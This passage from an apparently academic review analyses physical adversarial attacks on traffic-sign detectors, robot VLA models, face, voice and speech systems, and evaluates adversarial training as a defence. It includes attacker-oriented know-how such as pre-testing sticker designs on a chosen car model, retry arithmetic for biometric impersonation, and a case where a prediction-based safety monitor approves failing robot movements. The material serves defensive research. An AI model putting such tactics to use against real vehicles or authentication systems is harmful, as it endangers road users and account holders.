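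Abdullah and colleagues cite evidence that targeted attacks do transfer between speaker recognisers that accept any spoken text. These systems output one identity for the whole recording, so they lack the long sequences and large vocabularies that protect speech recognisers from transferred attacks. The researchers suggest adding a speech recogniser that first checks whether the person has said a required phrase, and they expect a transferred attack to fail at this step. But an attacker who can say or synthesise the phrase doesn't need to change the transcript. The perturbation only has to alter the apparent speaker and leave the words intelligible, which is much easier than forcing a new sentence.

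### Whether shared pretraining makes the fields more alike

In 2022, targeted attacks seemed to transfer commonly between image models but hardly ever between speech models. Speech and robot models now often start from public pretrained networks, and attacks on both transfer well to models closely related to the one the attack was built on. This suggests that the pretrained network a target started from may now predict transfer better than whether the target processes sound or images.

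The evidence that pretraining causes attacks to transfer is strongest for speech, because Olivier and colleagues compared models of the same architecture and similar accuracy with and without it. The robot results don't separate the possible causes, because OpenVLA-oft shares its original weights, architecture and much of its training with the surrogate, while π0 differs in all three.

π0 also shows that one shared component isn't enough. OpenVLA processes images with two pretrained encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, and the model on which π0 is based, PaliGemma, also contains SigLIP. The UPA-RFAS patch nevertheless had little effect on π0. Later training may have changed the two copies of SigLIP in different ways, or the patch may have relied mainly on DINOv2. Optimising a patch on SigLIP alone would help to distinguish these explanations.

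Shared pretraining is not always necessary for attacks to transfer. Every attack transferred between Abdullah and colleagues' small digit classifiers, which had no shared pretraining, but these classifiers had the same architecture and training data and a very simple task.

Shared pretraining also helps an attack disrupt an unseen model more than it helps the attack produce a chosen result. Among the recent attacks on speech and robot models, only Olivier and colleagues' attack put many of the attacker's chosen words into the transcript. The strong results on private copies of Whisper and on OpenVLA-oft came from attacks that only had to cause some kind of failure. Such attacks are a serious threat to a robot, which can drop or hit something after almost any wrong movement, but much less of a threat to a voice assistant.

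## From a wrong output to a system failure

A wrong model output doesn't always make the product fail. A car combines many camera frames before it brakes, a robot can correct a bad movement with the next one, and a voice assistant may ask for confirmation before it acts. An attack can therefore have quite different success rates at the model level and the system level. The model-level rate counts wrong outputs, such as video frames in which a detector misses a stop sign, while the system-level rate counts product failures, such as drives in which the car runs the sign.

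### Thirty tests on four cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested sign-hiding attacks on four commercially available car models from 2023 and 2024 that read road signs and show them to the driver. They name the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, one of which they did not test but included to protect the manufacturers. One of the tested cars recognises only stop signs, two recognise only speed limits and one recognises both, making five combinations of car and sign type.

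The researchers tried six sticker designs on each combination, for 30 tests in all. The designs came from three published attacks, each built on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. The attacks were a version of Eykholt and colleagues' RP2 that targets detectors, SIB (Zhao and colleagues, 2019) and FTE (Jia and colleagues, 2022). These were the only sign-hiding attacks that had been shown to work physically on an unfamiliar model. None had public code, so the researchers rebuilt them. Under the original conditions, the rebuilt attacks hid signs from the detector at rates of 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%, compared with published rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%. Poor copies are therefore unlikely to explain the results.

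Each car drove past each sign three times on the roof of a car park. An attack counted as a success only if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. The stickers had no effect on any run in 28 of the 30 tests and worked on every run in the other two. The success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar models. Both successes hid stop signs from the same car, which still recognised every altered speed-limit sign.

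The published success rates did not predict which attacks would work in these tests. RP2 had the lowest published rate against unfamiliar models, 18.9%, but one of its designs fooled a car on every run. FTE never worked, although it had the highest published rate, 89.8%, and had fooled a commercial car in its original paper.

Three runs can't rule out an attack that works occasionally. An attack that succeeds in 30% of drives would fail three times in a row about a third of the time. The researchers also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. The true share could be lower, because that figure counts every car sold by all five brands, including one brand they did not test and many models they never drove.

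### Signs that stay in memory

Wang, Xie and colleagues then investigated why the attacks did so badly. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars still responded to the missing sign in every trial. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed it. The researchers call this spatial memorisation.

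To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it, because a single detection is enough for the car to remember the sign. To invent a sign, the attack only has to work once. Suppose the car has ten separate chances to detect the sign, and the attack works with probability p at each:

hiding succeeds = p¹⁰

inventing succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each moment keeps it hidden in about 35% of drives. An attack that makes the system detect a sign that isn't there succeeds in about 65% of drives, even if it works only 10% of the time at each moment.

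These figures assume that the ten moments are independent, but the light, the print and the model change little during a drive, so a sticker that works at one moment will probably work at the next. If all ten moments had the same outcome, hiding would succeed in 90% of drives and inventing in 10%. The true figures probably lie between these and the figures for independent moments.

Wang, Xie and colleagues use a more general version, because an attack's success changes with distance. They divide the approach into n equal stretches and measure fᵢ, the share of frames in which the attack works in stretch i. If the car travels at speed v and needs a time t to memorise a sign, it covers a distance of v · t for each chance. A car that normally detects the sign from a distance d therefore gets d / (v · t) chances, spread over the n stretches:

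SysHA (hiding) = Π fᵢ^(d / nvt)

SysAA (inventing) = 1 − Π (1 − fᵢ)^(d / nvt)

If an attack always works in one half of the approach and never in the other, its average success rate over all frames is 50%. These formulas give 0% for hiding an object and 100% for inventing one.

The researchers printed the three hiding attacks, measured them outdoors at up to 30 metres, and applied the first formula. The table shows results against the models the attacks were built on and against six others. The "frames" columns give model-level rates, and the SysHA columns estimate system-level success.

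| Attack | Original model: frames | Original model: SysHA | Other models: frames | Other models: SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The success rates of RP2 and FTE, which started in the range of roughly 50% to 90%, dropped to 6.6% or less, as the paper's introduction says can happen, but SIB kept about half its effect. RP2 worked in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, which gives the car time to detect the sign. SIB never fell below 56.6% at any distance.

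Attacks that invent a sign show the opposite pattern. In the white-box test, SIB's method for inventing signs worked in only about a third as many frames as its method for hiding them, yet its estimated system-level rate was 87.6%. A refinement that improved another such attack's frame-level performance by 22% raised its system-level rate only from 98.2% to 100%.

The formula also implies that hiding a sign gets easier as the car goes faster, because the car has fewer chances to detect it. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 miles an hour, the speed limit on the roof, and about 2.2 seconds at 30 miles an hour. If the car needs one second to memorise a sign and the attack works in 90% of frames, SysHA is 24% at the lower speed and 79% at the higher one. The roof tests were therefore harder for the attacker than ordinary driving, and 6.67% may be too low for normal traffic.

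Memorisation can't explain all the attacks' failures either. No design fooled the one car that did not memorise signs, and the car that two of the designs fooled memorised both kinds of sign. The commercial models may have been too different from YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN for the attacks to transfer, but the researchers couldn't inspect the cars' software to check.

Some attacks, such as Eykholt and colleagues' original stickers, make a car misread one sign as another. Their effect depends on whether the car keeps its first reading or replaces it with later ones, which the study did not test. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work at long range. If later readings replace it, a speed-limit attack has to work just before the car passes the sign. A success rate averaged over a whole drive, such as the 84.8% of frames in the original road test, doesn't show which of these conditions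 an attack meets.

### Whether the car reacts in time

Even a car without this kind of memory can miss a sign in most frames and still stop. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed printed stop signs from a real road and measured how often four detectors found them at each distance. They then ran a simulated car with tracking, planning and control software, and removed its detections at random to match the measured rates. The car drove at 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour, ten times at each speed. It never ran a stop sign under any of the five attacks, although the best had a model-level success rate of 71.2%.

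This is because the tracker picked up the attacked sign before the car had to start braking. At 30 miles an hour the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and one detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away.

The 71.2% is also misleading. It is the average miss rate over nine distance ranges out to 45 metres, but YOLOv2, the detector in that test, never found even a clean stop sign beyond 20 metres. The same average for the clean sign is about 66%, so the stickers added only about 5 percentage points.

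The simulation may still have been too favourable to the car because it removed detections at random. This scatters the missed frames, and a tracker can bridge short gaps. On a real road, misses probably come in longer runs because the viewing angle and light change slowly.

Wang, Luo and colleagues also redesigned the attacks to take the whole system into account, based on the sizes at which an approaching camera would see the stop sign and the distance the car needed to brake. In simulation, the rate of stop-sign violations rose from zero to around 70%.

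A single detection of an invented sign is enough to change a car's behaviour only if it comes early. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design posters that look like logos or street art to most people but that a car's detector recognises as road signs. In a simulator, a car stopped unnecessarily for their false stop sign in all ten runs, but never for signs made with older methods. The detector recognised one of those older signs only within about 15 metres, too late to affect the car's decision.

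Ma and colleagues also drove two commercial vehicles past their posters, ten times in each set-up. The display showed a false 5 km/h limit or a false warning of children crossing in 97% of runs. The calculation for invented signs would predict such a high rate, but the comparison with the 6.67% for hidden signs isn't controlled, since the attacks, signs and vehicles differ. The researchers in both studies of commercial cars recorded what appeared on the display but didn't test whether the car braked.

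### Errors that robots correct or make worse

Li and colleagues write in their survey that errors in perception "propagate and amplify throughout the system". The road-sign tests show that tracking and memory can also absorb them. A robot arm can amplify or absorb errors because it works in a closed loop. A small error may leave the gripper close enough to its target for the next movement to correct it, or it may cause the gripper to knock the object over.

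In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured both the size of a robot's action errors and whether it could finish the task afterwards. They showed a patch to a simulated robot controlled by OpenVLA-OFT, removed it after a set time, and let the same model continue for the remaining steps. Then they repeated the run without the patch but added random errors to the robot's movements, equal in size to those the patch had caused. In one version the errors took a new direction each time, and in another they always pointed the same way. The table gives the percentage of long tasks the robot completed after the disturbance ended.

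| Time since the patch took effect | Optimised patch | Random patch | Equal errors, changing direction | Equal errors, fixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 77.9 | 94.8 | 97.4 | 92.2 |
| 0.4 seconds | 70.7 | 93.3 | 97.3 | 96.0 |
| 0.8 seconds | 64.9 | 94.6 | 93.2 | 94.6 |
| 2 seconds | 36.2 | 95.7 | 89.9 | 87.0 |

After two seconds, the robot could still finish 36.2% of tasks in one case and about 90% in the others, even though the action errors were equally large. The size of a model's error is therefore a poor guide to whether the robot will fail. The direction in which the error pushes the arm at a particular point in the task probably matters more. The patch existed only as pixels in the simulated camera images, so these figures don't show how a printed patch would perform.

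A physical fault can cause lasting damage without an attacker. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) describes a test in which a robot worked with one joint locked, and the joint was then released. The longer the joint stayed locked, the less often the robot completed its task afterwards.

Wang and colleagues optimised a patch on the opening frames of a task, designing it to make errors accumulate. They chose the direction that would bend the arm's path as sharply as possible and trained the patch to push the arm that way. Most movements changed direction by 30 to 60 degrees as soon as the patch appeared. An earlier patch caused brief deviations from which the robot usually recovered. On a physical arm, the new patch lowered success from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 attempts in each condition.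 They did not test an unoptimised patch on the arm, so some of that drop may come from the mere presence of an 18-centimetre printed square.

Their attack was less effective on short tasks with little room to move, where the robot could correct small deviations before the end. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with a patterned ball, the attack was also less effective on tasks that tolerate error, such as pressing a stapler, than on tasks that need precision, though success still fell by 16% to 29%. The robot's path deviated by 19% to 27% even in some attempts that partly succeeded, so counting only failed tasks would miss some of the effect.

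Some robot models both choose a movement and predict what the camera will see next, and engineers hope to use the prediction as a safety check. In *BadWAM*, Li, Yang and Wang (2026) digitally altered the camera images and reduced one such model's success rate in simulation from 96.5% to 43.1%. When they designed the attack to leave the prediction intact, the robot's movements tended to change more in failed attempts at the task than in successful ones, but the amount of change in the prediction overlapped between the two groups. A monitor that checked only the predicted images could therefore approve a movement that makes the task fail.

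### Evading a search and passing as someone else

The calculations for hidden and invented signs also apply to face recognition. To stay unrecognised in a place with many cameras, a person has to evade recognition in every usable image, much as a sticker has to hide a stop sign at every moment. If a disguise works on 90% of images and the results are independent, it works on all 20 images in a set about 12% of the time. If a system checks only one photograph, perhaps when a banned customer applies for a new account, the person has to evade recognition only once.

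Passing as a particular person at a login needs only one accepted attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the system allows k attempts before it locks, the chance of getting in is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attacker with a 10% chance of success on each of five independent attempts has about a 41% chance of succeeding at least once. Retries help less if nothing changes between them, because the same glasses in front of the same camera will usually give the same result. Under the stricter of Sharif and colleagues' matching rules, one wearer of the adversarial glasses passed in almost half of his images, so a few tries might have been enough. Another wearer never passed, so retrying would not have helped.

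An attacker's chance of success also depends on how the system combines results from several images. If it requires three matches in a row, an impersonator with a 10% chance per image has only a 0.1% chance of passing on the first three, assuming the results are independent. The same rule makes evasion easier, because one recognised image is no longer enough to identify the person. Limiting retries restricts only the attempts that the system can count, so an attacker can still practise on another copy of the software.

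The same logic applies to voice verification, which checks a claimed identity. An attacker needs only one accepted recording, and a lockout after a few failures limits the number of tries.

### Commands that take several steps

To make a voice assistant do something specific, an attacker may need to get through a wake word, the command itself and a confirmation. All of them have to succeed in the same attempt:

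success = P(wake word) · P(command) · P(confirmation)

If the three steps of an attack have chances of 80%, 50% and 60%, multiplying them gives a 24% chance of overall success, lower than that of any single step. Carlini and colleagues measured success rates of 95% for their distorted "OK Google" and 40% for "Call 911", so the full sequence would work about 38% of the time if the two results were independent. A confirmation step lowers the chance further and may let people nearby hear the assistant's question. The step protects less if the attacker can play a recorded "yes" at the right moment.

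Retries can reverse much of this. An attack that has a 24% chance of working on each attempt has about a 75% chance of working at least once in five independent attempts. Many failed attempts have no visible effect because the assistant doesn't wake up or doesn't recognize the command, so the owner may not notice them.

An attacker who only wants to spoil a transcript doesn't need a wake word, a confirmation or a chosen sentence, and so avoids the difficulty of making long sequences transfer between models. A long recording also offers many chances to alter an important word. But a high word error rate isn't always a system failure. A reader will probably notice a nonsensical transcript and ask for the recording, whereas one missing "not" in an otherwise accurate transcript could go unnoticed.

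### Low averages and large fleets

This evidence may mean that laboratory attacks overstate the danger. Most of the sign-hiding designs failed on real cars, and the published attacks caused no violations in a complete simulated driving system. Failing to recognize a sign also doesn't lead directly to a crash. The four cars display detected signs to a human driver, who can usually see a stop sign with stickers on it. A map that includes the sign could also help, though Wang, Xie and colleagues found no evidence that the brands they tested combine map data with the camera for this purpose.

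The other reading is based on the two designs that worked every time. The 6.67% is an average over combinations of attack, car and sign, and an attacker has no reason to use an average combination. Cars of the same model with the same software are likely to share the weakness. If 10,000 cars pass a junction each day and 1% are a model that the stickers reliably fool, about 100 cars a day will fail to show the sign. Similarly, an attack that gets into one account in a thousand would open about 1,000 accounts out of a million if the attacker could try them all.

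For hidden road signs, the first reading applies to an attacker who puts up a published design and hopes it works on any car that passes. It is much less reassuring if the attacker first tests designs on a chosen car model. Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented their cars, and they needed a little over two hours per vehicle to test 12 attack designs and two clean signs. An attacker could do the same and keep only the designs that work.

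## Training models on adversarial examples

In adversarial training, a manufacturer can search for attacks on its own model before anyone else does, then train the model on those it finds. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, tested this method on a compact object detector of the kind used in road vehicles. They trained one copy on pictures of stop signs with adversarial patches and compared it with the ordinary detector. The table gives attack success rates. An attack succeeded if the detector missed the object, gave it the wrong class or placed its box badly, so the rates measure model errors.

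| Object attacked | Patch | Ordinary detector | Trained on stop-sign patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | RP2 | 70.1% | 15.3% |
| Stop sign | FTE | 85.1% | 18.7% |
| Traffic light | wide | 72.9% | 48.3% |
| Car | fixed position | 91.3% | 61.4% |
| Person | rectangular | 68.5% | 67.6% |
| Person | square | 58.7% | 64.6% |

The training slightly reduced performance on clean pictures. Mean average precision, a score that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections, fell from 56.2% to 53.9%. Attacks on stop signs succeeded less than a quarter as often, but the training gave no protection against attacks on people. Wu and colleagues apparently built the patches using the ordinary detector, so an attacker who targeted the trained copy would probably do better than the results in the last column. They also propose a rival defence, which gave them a reason to look for gaps in this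 one.

### An attack inside every training step

Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that give a low average loss on clean examples. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss low even after the worst permitted perturbation:

minimise over θ: E over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the developer's. One round of training goes as follows:

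1. Take a batch of clean inputs x with their correct outputs y.
2. Start each δ at zero or at small random values.
3. Improve each δ with k steps of projected gradient descent.
4. Adjust θ to lower the loss on x + δ.

The next round needs new perturbations because the model has changed.

Ordinary training runs one forward and one backward pass per batch. Each inner step adds another pair of passes, so training with k inner steps takes k + 1 pairs, and seven steps take about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. Training against physical attacks takes even more. If each inner step averages over ten simulated views, as in EOT, seven steps take 70 pairs of passes, and the weight update takes one more.

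"Free" adversarial training can save time by using one backward pass to compute the gradients for both the perturbation δ and the model parameters θ. It updates both at once and reuses each batch several times. *Robustness and Understandability of Deep Models* (Ghiasi, 2022) reports that training with two separate inner steps took 3.46 times as long as the free version.

The inner loop only approximates the worst δ, and a weak search can make a model look safer than it is. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) retested a defended detector called AARD, whose developers had reported an average precision of 41.5% under attack. When they kept ε the same but made the attack's steps a quarter of the size, AARD's score fell to 0.7%, lower than the 1.3% of an undefended detector.

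### Accuracy on clean inputs and on other attacks

Adversarial training aims to make a model give the same answer for every input within ε of a training example. The model then can't rely on fine detail that an attacker could alter, even when that detail helps to tell objects apart. Li and colleagues measured the effect on Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, using a collection of everyday photographs. The ordinary version scored 80.4% on clean pictures and 0.1% under attack. With adversarial training, the clean score fell to 58.5% and the score under attack rose to 19.0%.

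That is a loss of about 22 points on clean pictures, compared with about 2 in the stop-sign test. The two tests used different detectors and pictures, but much of the difference probably comes from what the attacker was allowed to change during training. Li, Chen and Hu's attacker could change every pixel by up to 8 of its 255 levels, while the stop-sign detector only had to withstand patches on one kind of object.

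Keeping adversarial training within a narrow limit reduces its drawbacks but also the protection it gives. *SABER* (2025) tests BEVDet, a detector that combines several car cameras into a view from above. The researchers replaced 10% of the training data with adversarial examples made by projected gradient descent and trained for two more epochs. An adversarial three-dimensional object placed in the scene still lowered the detector's scores substantially, even though the researchers had optimised the object on the ordinary model. Because two epochs is little training, this is evidence against a brief version of the defence. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also found that robustness varied when models trained on one attack faced others.

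It is harder to choose what the inner loop should maximise when a driving model performs detection, prediction and planning in a single network. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) argues that each part has its own objective and contributes differently to the final decision. The perturbation that most disturbs the detector may therefore have little effect on the planned route.

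### Lechner's robots

A less accurate robot drops more objects and has more collisions, even when nobody is attacking it. In 2021, Lechner and colleagues concluded that adversarial training was not ready for robot learning. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), Lechner, Amini and colleagues examined whether newer methods had changed that. They trained 456 models and tried five improvements: larger networks, vision transformers, smoother activation functions, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), and adversarial weight perturbation, which also disturbs the model's parameters during training.

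In the driving task, each network steered a simulated car from camera images. It learned from a human driver's recordings, made in summer and winter, and then drove 200 times in those seasons and 200 times in autumn or at night. Most of the ordinarily trained networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. The large network and the vision transformer performed best under strong adversarial training, but no network drove safely at the largest values of ε. Adversarial training made every design drive worse in autumn and at night. Lechner and colleagues describe no attacker in these runs, so the test measured how much the training harmed driving but not how well it protected against attacks.

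In the gesture task, a mobile robot had to recognise three hand signals. The researchers had 2,029 pictures for training and validation and collected 459 more as a realistic test. An ordinary ResNet50, a common image network, classified 93.5% of the test pictures correctly, but only 2.3% of the validation pictures under attack. After adversarial training with ε = 4, accuracy fell to 68.6% on the test pictures and rose to 77.0% on the attacked validation pictures. Earlier trials with the physical robot had suggested that it needed a validation accuracy above 90% to work acceptably.

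In the third task, a robot used lidar to follow a person. Some networks were trained with a method that guarantees the robot will not drive into an obstacle ahead. Ordinary networks classified up to 85.7% of the scans correctly. None of the networks with the guarantee reached the 80% that the robot needed, and under the strictest definition of an obstacle they scored between 51% and 54%.

Lechner and colleagues concluded that the loss of ordinary performance still outweighed the gain in robustness "by an order of magnitude". The gesture results don't support this in percentage points, since ResNet50 gained about 75 points under attack and lost about 25 without one. The claim makes more sense if it compares the loss with the few points that the newer methods recovered.

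Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If an attacker alters a share q of the pictures,

overall accuracy = (1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · attacked accuracy

For ResNet50, adversarial training improves overall accuracy only if q is above 25%, far more than most robots will ever face. The largest vision transformer, trained with adversarial weight perturbation, scored 88.9% on the test pictures and 89.7% under attack. The best ordinary network scored 94.1% and 0.8%, so the transformer is more accurate overall once q exceeds about 5.5%. These thresholds are rough because the clean and attacked scores come from different sets of pictures and the formula treats all mistakes as equally serious. Even so, the tradeoff is much better for the largest model than the overall conclusion suggests. The 89.7% may be too high, because the test attack was fairly simple and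 came from the same family that researchers use for training.

### Robots that start from pretrained models

VLA models are much larger than the networks in those tests, and developers can adjust one part while leaving the rest alone. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, retrained only OpenVLA's visual encoder E:

minimise a · ‖E(x) − E₀(x)‖² + (1 − a) · ‖E(x + δ) − E₀(x)‖²

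E₀ is the original encoder, and a sets the balance between the two terms. The left-hand term keeps the vectors for clean images where they were, so the rest of the model still works. The right-hand term moves the vectors for patched images towards those for clean images.

The inner loop takes little compute because all the images share one patch. The method improves the patch by one step in each of 50,000 rounds and replaces it with random noise every 1,000 rounds so that the encoder doesn't overfit to one pattern.

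*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) added a constraint on attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to a movement. Its method, SARF, also trains only the encoder. A frozen teacher model receives the clean image and a student model receives the altered one. The training penalises the student for differing from the teacher in its image vectors, in the attention that leads to actions, and in the similarities between parts of the image that matter for the instruction. Without the attention term, the failure rate under attack on one group of tasks rose from 17.0% to 87.5%.

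The table averages the published failure rates over four groups of simulated tasks. Wang, Han and colleagues designed the movement attack for OpenVLA in 2024. Zhang and colleagues designed the attention attack themselves. It draws the model's attention to the patch.

| Patch | Ordinary OpenVLA | Xu and colleagues' training | SARF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 26.8% | 23.5% |
| Random | 49.5% | 27.2% | 24.6% |
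| Movement attack | 97.3% | 78.3% | 26.8% |
| Xu and colleagues' attack | 100% | 65.8% | 27.4% |
| Attention attack | 100% | 96.6% | 28.6% |

Xu and colleagues' training removed nearly all the effect of a random patch but gave almost no protection against the attention attack, which the training had not included. The comparison with SARF may not be fully controlled, because its two columns may come from separate experiments. Zhang and colleagues report exactly the same failure rates for the trained model as Xu and colleagues had already published, wherever a published figure exists.

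The small loss on clean images doesn't overturn Lechner and colleagues' finding, because these patches cover about 5% of the image, whereas Lechner's attacker could alter every pixel. The clean tests also use familiar simulated tasks, unlike the autumn and night drives that exposed the earlier networks' weakness. On a physical arm, SARF raised average success against a printed patch from 23.0% to 65.0%, close to the ordinary model's 72.0% without a patch. Zhang and colleagues did not report how often the SARF-trained arm succeeded without a patch, so any loss there is unknown.

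These gains shrank under an adaptive attack, which is a harder test. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, a later paper from the same group, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied Xu and colleagues' training to OpenVLA-OFT and then optimised new patches against the trained model. On one group of tasks, called Goal, the trained model's success rate was 96.2% with the old patches and 85.4% with the new ones. On long tasks, it fell from 85.2% to 43.8%. The ordinary model completed only 10.0% of the long tasks under attack, so the training still helped, but the new patches removed about half of its apparent benefit.

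SARF's result is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues report that when they rebuilt the attention patch against the SARF-trained model, the model failed on 26.5% of Goal tasks and 56.8% of long tasks. The later paper, which apparently used patches built on the ordinary model, gives rates of 27.0% and 56.8%. Rebuilding a patch for a defended model should make it more effective, as it did against the other defence. The near-identical figures suggest that either the search failed to find better patches or one of the papers describes its patches wrongly.

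The rebuilt patch also used the attention-based loss that SARF trains the model to resist. The test would be more informative if another group optimised a patch against the SARF-trained model to target the arm's movements. Zhang and colleagues list attacks by third parties as future work.

### Faces and voices outside the training set

Developers usually train a face network to classify the people in its training set, then discard the classification layer and keep the embedding. Adversarial training against this classifier alters images of one person in the set so that the network classifies them as another. But an attacker on the deployed system wants to match an enrolled person who was probably never in that set.

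The inner loop can instead compare x + δ with another photograph rather than a stored vector, while keeping the attacker's losses for dodging and impersonation. Dodging uses a second picture of the same person, and impersonation uses a picture z of someone else. The outer loop then adjusts the network to undo the effect. Choosing z is difficult. In a training set of 10,000 people, each person has 9,999 others to impersonate, and searching all of them in every round would take a lot of computation. Searching only the current batch is feasible but will often miss the person who is easiest to impersonate.

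Training also changes the embedding of every face, so new embeddings may no longer match the stored ones. The operator then has to recompute the stored embeddings from the original photographs, or ask people to enrol again if it didn't keep the photographs. A loss term like Xu and colleagues', which keeps the embeddings of clean inputs close to those from the original encoder, could reduce this problem.

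In face recognition, any accuracy lost through adversarial training appears in the rates of false matches, which accept the wrong person, and false non-matches, which reject the right one. A network that ignores small changes in a face may also ignore small differences between people, which brings the similarity scores of matching and non-matching pairs closer together. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.1 and averages of 0.7 for the same person and 0.1 for different people. A threshold of about 0.47 gives one false match in 10,000 comparisons and rejects the right person about 1% of the time. If adversarial training lowers the same-person average to 0.6 and changes nothing else, the false match rate stays the same, but false non-matches rise to about 10%.

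If the scores for pairs of different people rise instead, false matches increase until the operator raises the threshold, which again rejects more genuine users. The invented numbers show only the direction of the effect, and its size would depend on the network. Comparisons between defences need a fixed false match rate, because otherwise a network that gives everyone lower scores would seem to resist impersonation when it is only rejecting more people. The same applies to voice verification.

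### Speech

In adversarial training of a speech recogniser, the inner loop searches for a perturbation that maximises the loss for the correct transcript. This loss covers the whole sentence, so making one word extremely unlikely can raise it sharply while the other words stay correct. The search may therefore concentrate the perturbation on a few words that are easy to disrupt, leaving the model untrained against attacks on the rest.

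Models that write a transcript piece by piece, such as Whisper, normally receive the correct previous words during training. In use they receive their own output, so one early mistake can cause others that the inner loop never produced. Robots have a similar problem, because recorded demonstrations don't contain the images a camera would capture after a patch had sent the arm off course.

Longer recordings require more computation because every inner step has to process the whole recording. At 16,000 samples a second, a ten-second recording contains 160,000 numbers, about as many as one of OpenVLA's colour images, and a thirty-second recording contains three times as many.

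The limit on δ needs to suit sound as well, and a fixed ε per sample ignores how loud the recording is. A limit relative to the whole recording is

‖δ‖ ≤ ‖x‖ · 10^(−s/20)

where s is how many decibels quieter the perturbation must be. This adjusts for the volume of each recording but not for pauses within it. A hearing threshold does both, and since it depends only on the clean recording, the developer can compute it once and store it.

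The choice of s determines which attacks the training covers. Training at 30 decibels, the level of Olivier and colleagues' attack, would not cover the much louder attacks that Jin and colleagues used on commercial services.

Speech researchers measure the result by word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

Nafez and colleagues tested privately fine-tuned speech recognisers and found average error rates equivalent to two or three errors in a 15-word sentence on clean audio and about 14 under attack. Their defensive fine-tuning reduced the 14 to about four. An early version of the defence, which trained only against perturbations built on the original public model, gave limited protection. This fits the logic of adversarial training, where the inner loop is supposed to search for the current model's weaknesses.

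### The data available to each field

Adversarial training generally needs more data than ordinary training, because the model has to learn the right answer for each example and for inputs close to it. It may also need a larger model. Lechner and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a network needs at least about n · d parameters to fit n examples smoothly, where d is the number of values in each example. For their roughly 1,800 training pictures of gestures, each 256 × 256 pixels in three colours, this is about 360 million parameters. Their networks ranged from 22 million to 304 million parameters, and the largest was the most robust. The theorem is only a rough guide for real pictures, but it helps explain why small networks did so badly.

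| Field | Where training data come from | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | cameras on cars in ordinary use | labelling objects and finding rare scenes |
| Robots | people guiding a robot through a task | time and equipment for each demonstration |
| Face and voice identification | pictures and recordings of identifiable people | consent and legal limits |
| Speech recognition | recordings, with or without transcripts | computing time, and transcripts for the final stage |

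A car collects images whenever someone drives it, and a steering model can learn from the driver's actions without any labelling, whereas a person usually has to guide a robot arm through every demonstration. OpenVLA's developers pooled about 970,000 demonstrations from many laboratories, but that is still small compared with the image collections used to pretrain its encoders. Xu and colleagues suspect that the smaller dataset affects robustness. Their optimised patches tended to look like robot arms, which suggests that the encoder had overfitted to the arm visible in nearly every training picture.

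Permission is often the obstacle to training on faces and voices. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation classes biometric data used to identify someone as special-category data, which organisations may process only with explicit consent or on another listed ground. A customer who agrees to log in by face has not necessarily agreed to let the company train a model on the picture. Pairwise training also needs several pictures of each person, which rules out many of the photographs a company could lawfully use.

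Speech recognition has the most raw data. Developers pretrained a large version of Wav2Vec2 on about 53,000 hours of audiobook recordings without transcripts. The inner loop of adversarial training doesn't need transcripts either if it uses a loss like Xu and colleagues', which compares a model's vectors for clean and altered inputs. The obstacle is then the computation needed to repeat every pass k more times over tens of thousands of hours of audio.

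### Reusing a robust encoder

If a robust encoder kept its robustness in new tasks, one organisation could pay for the training and others could build on the result. Li, Chen and Hu tested this with object detectors. They started from a network adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then trained the whole detector adversarially. Compared with adversarial training that started from an ordinary network, this raised Faster R-CNN's score from 58.5% to 69.7% on clean images and from 19.0% to 32.2% on attacked images. The detector still needed adversarial training of its own.

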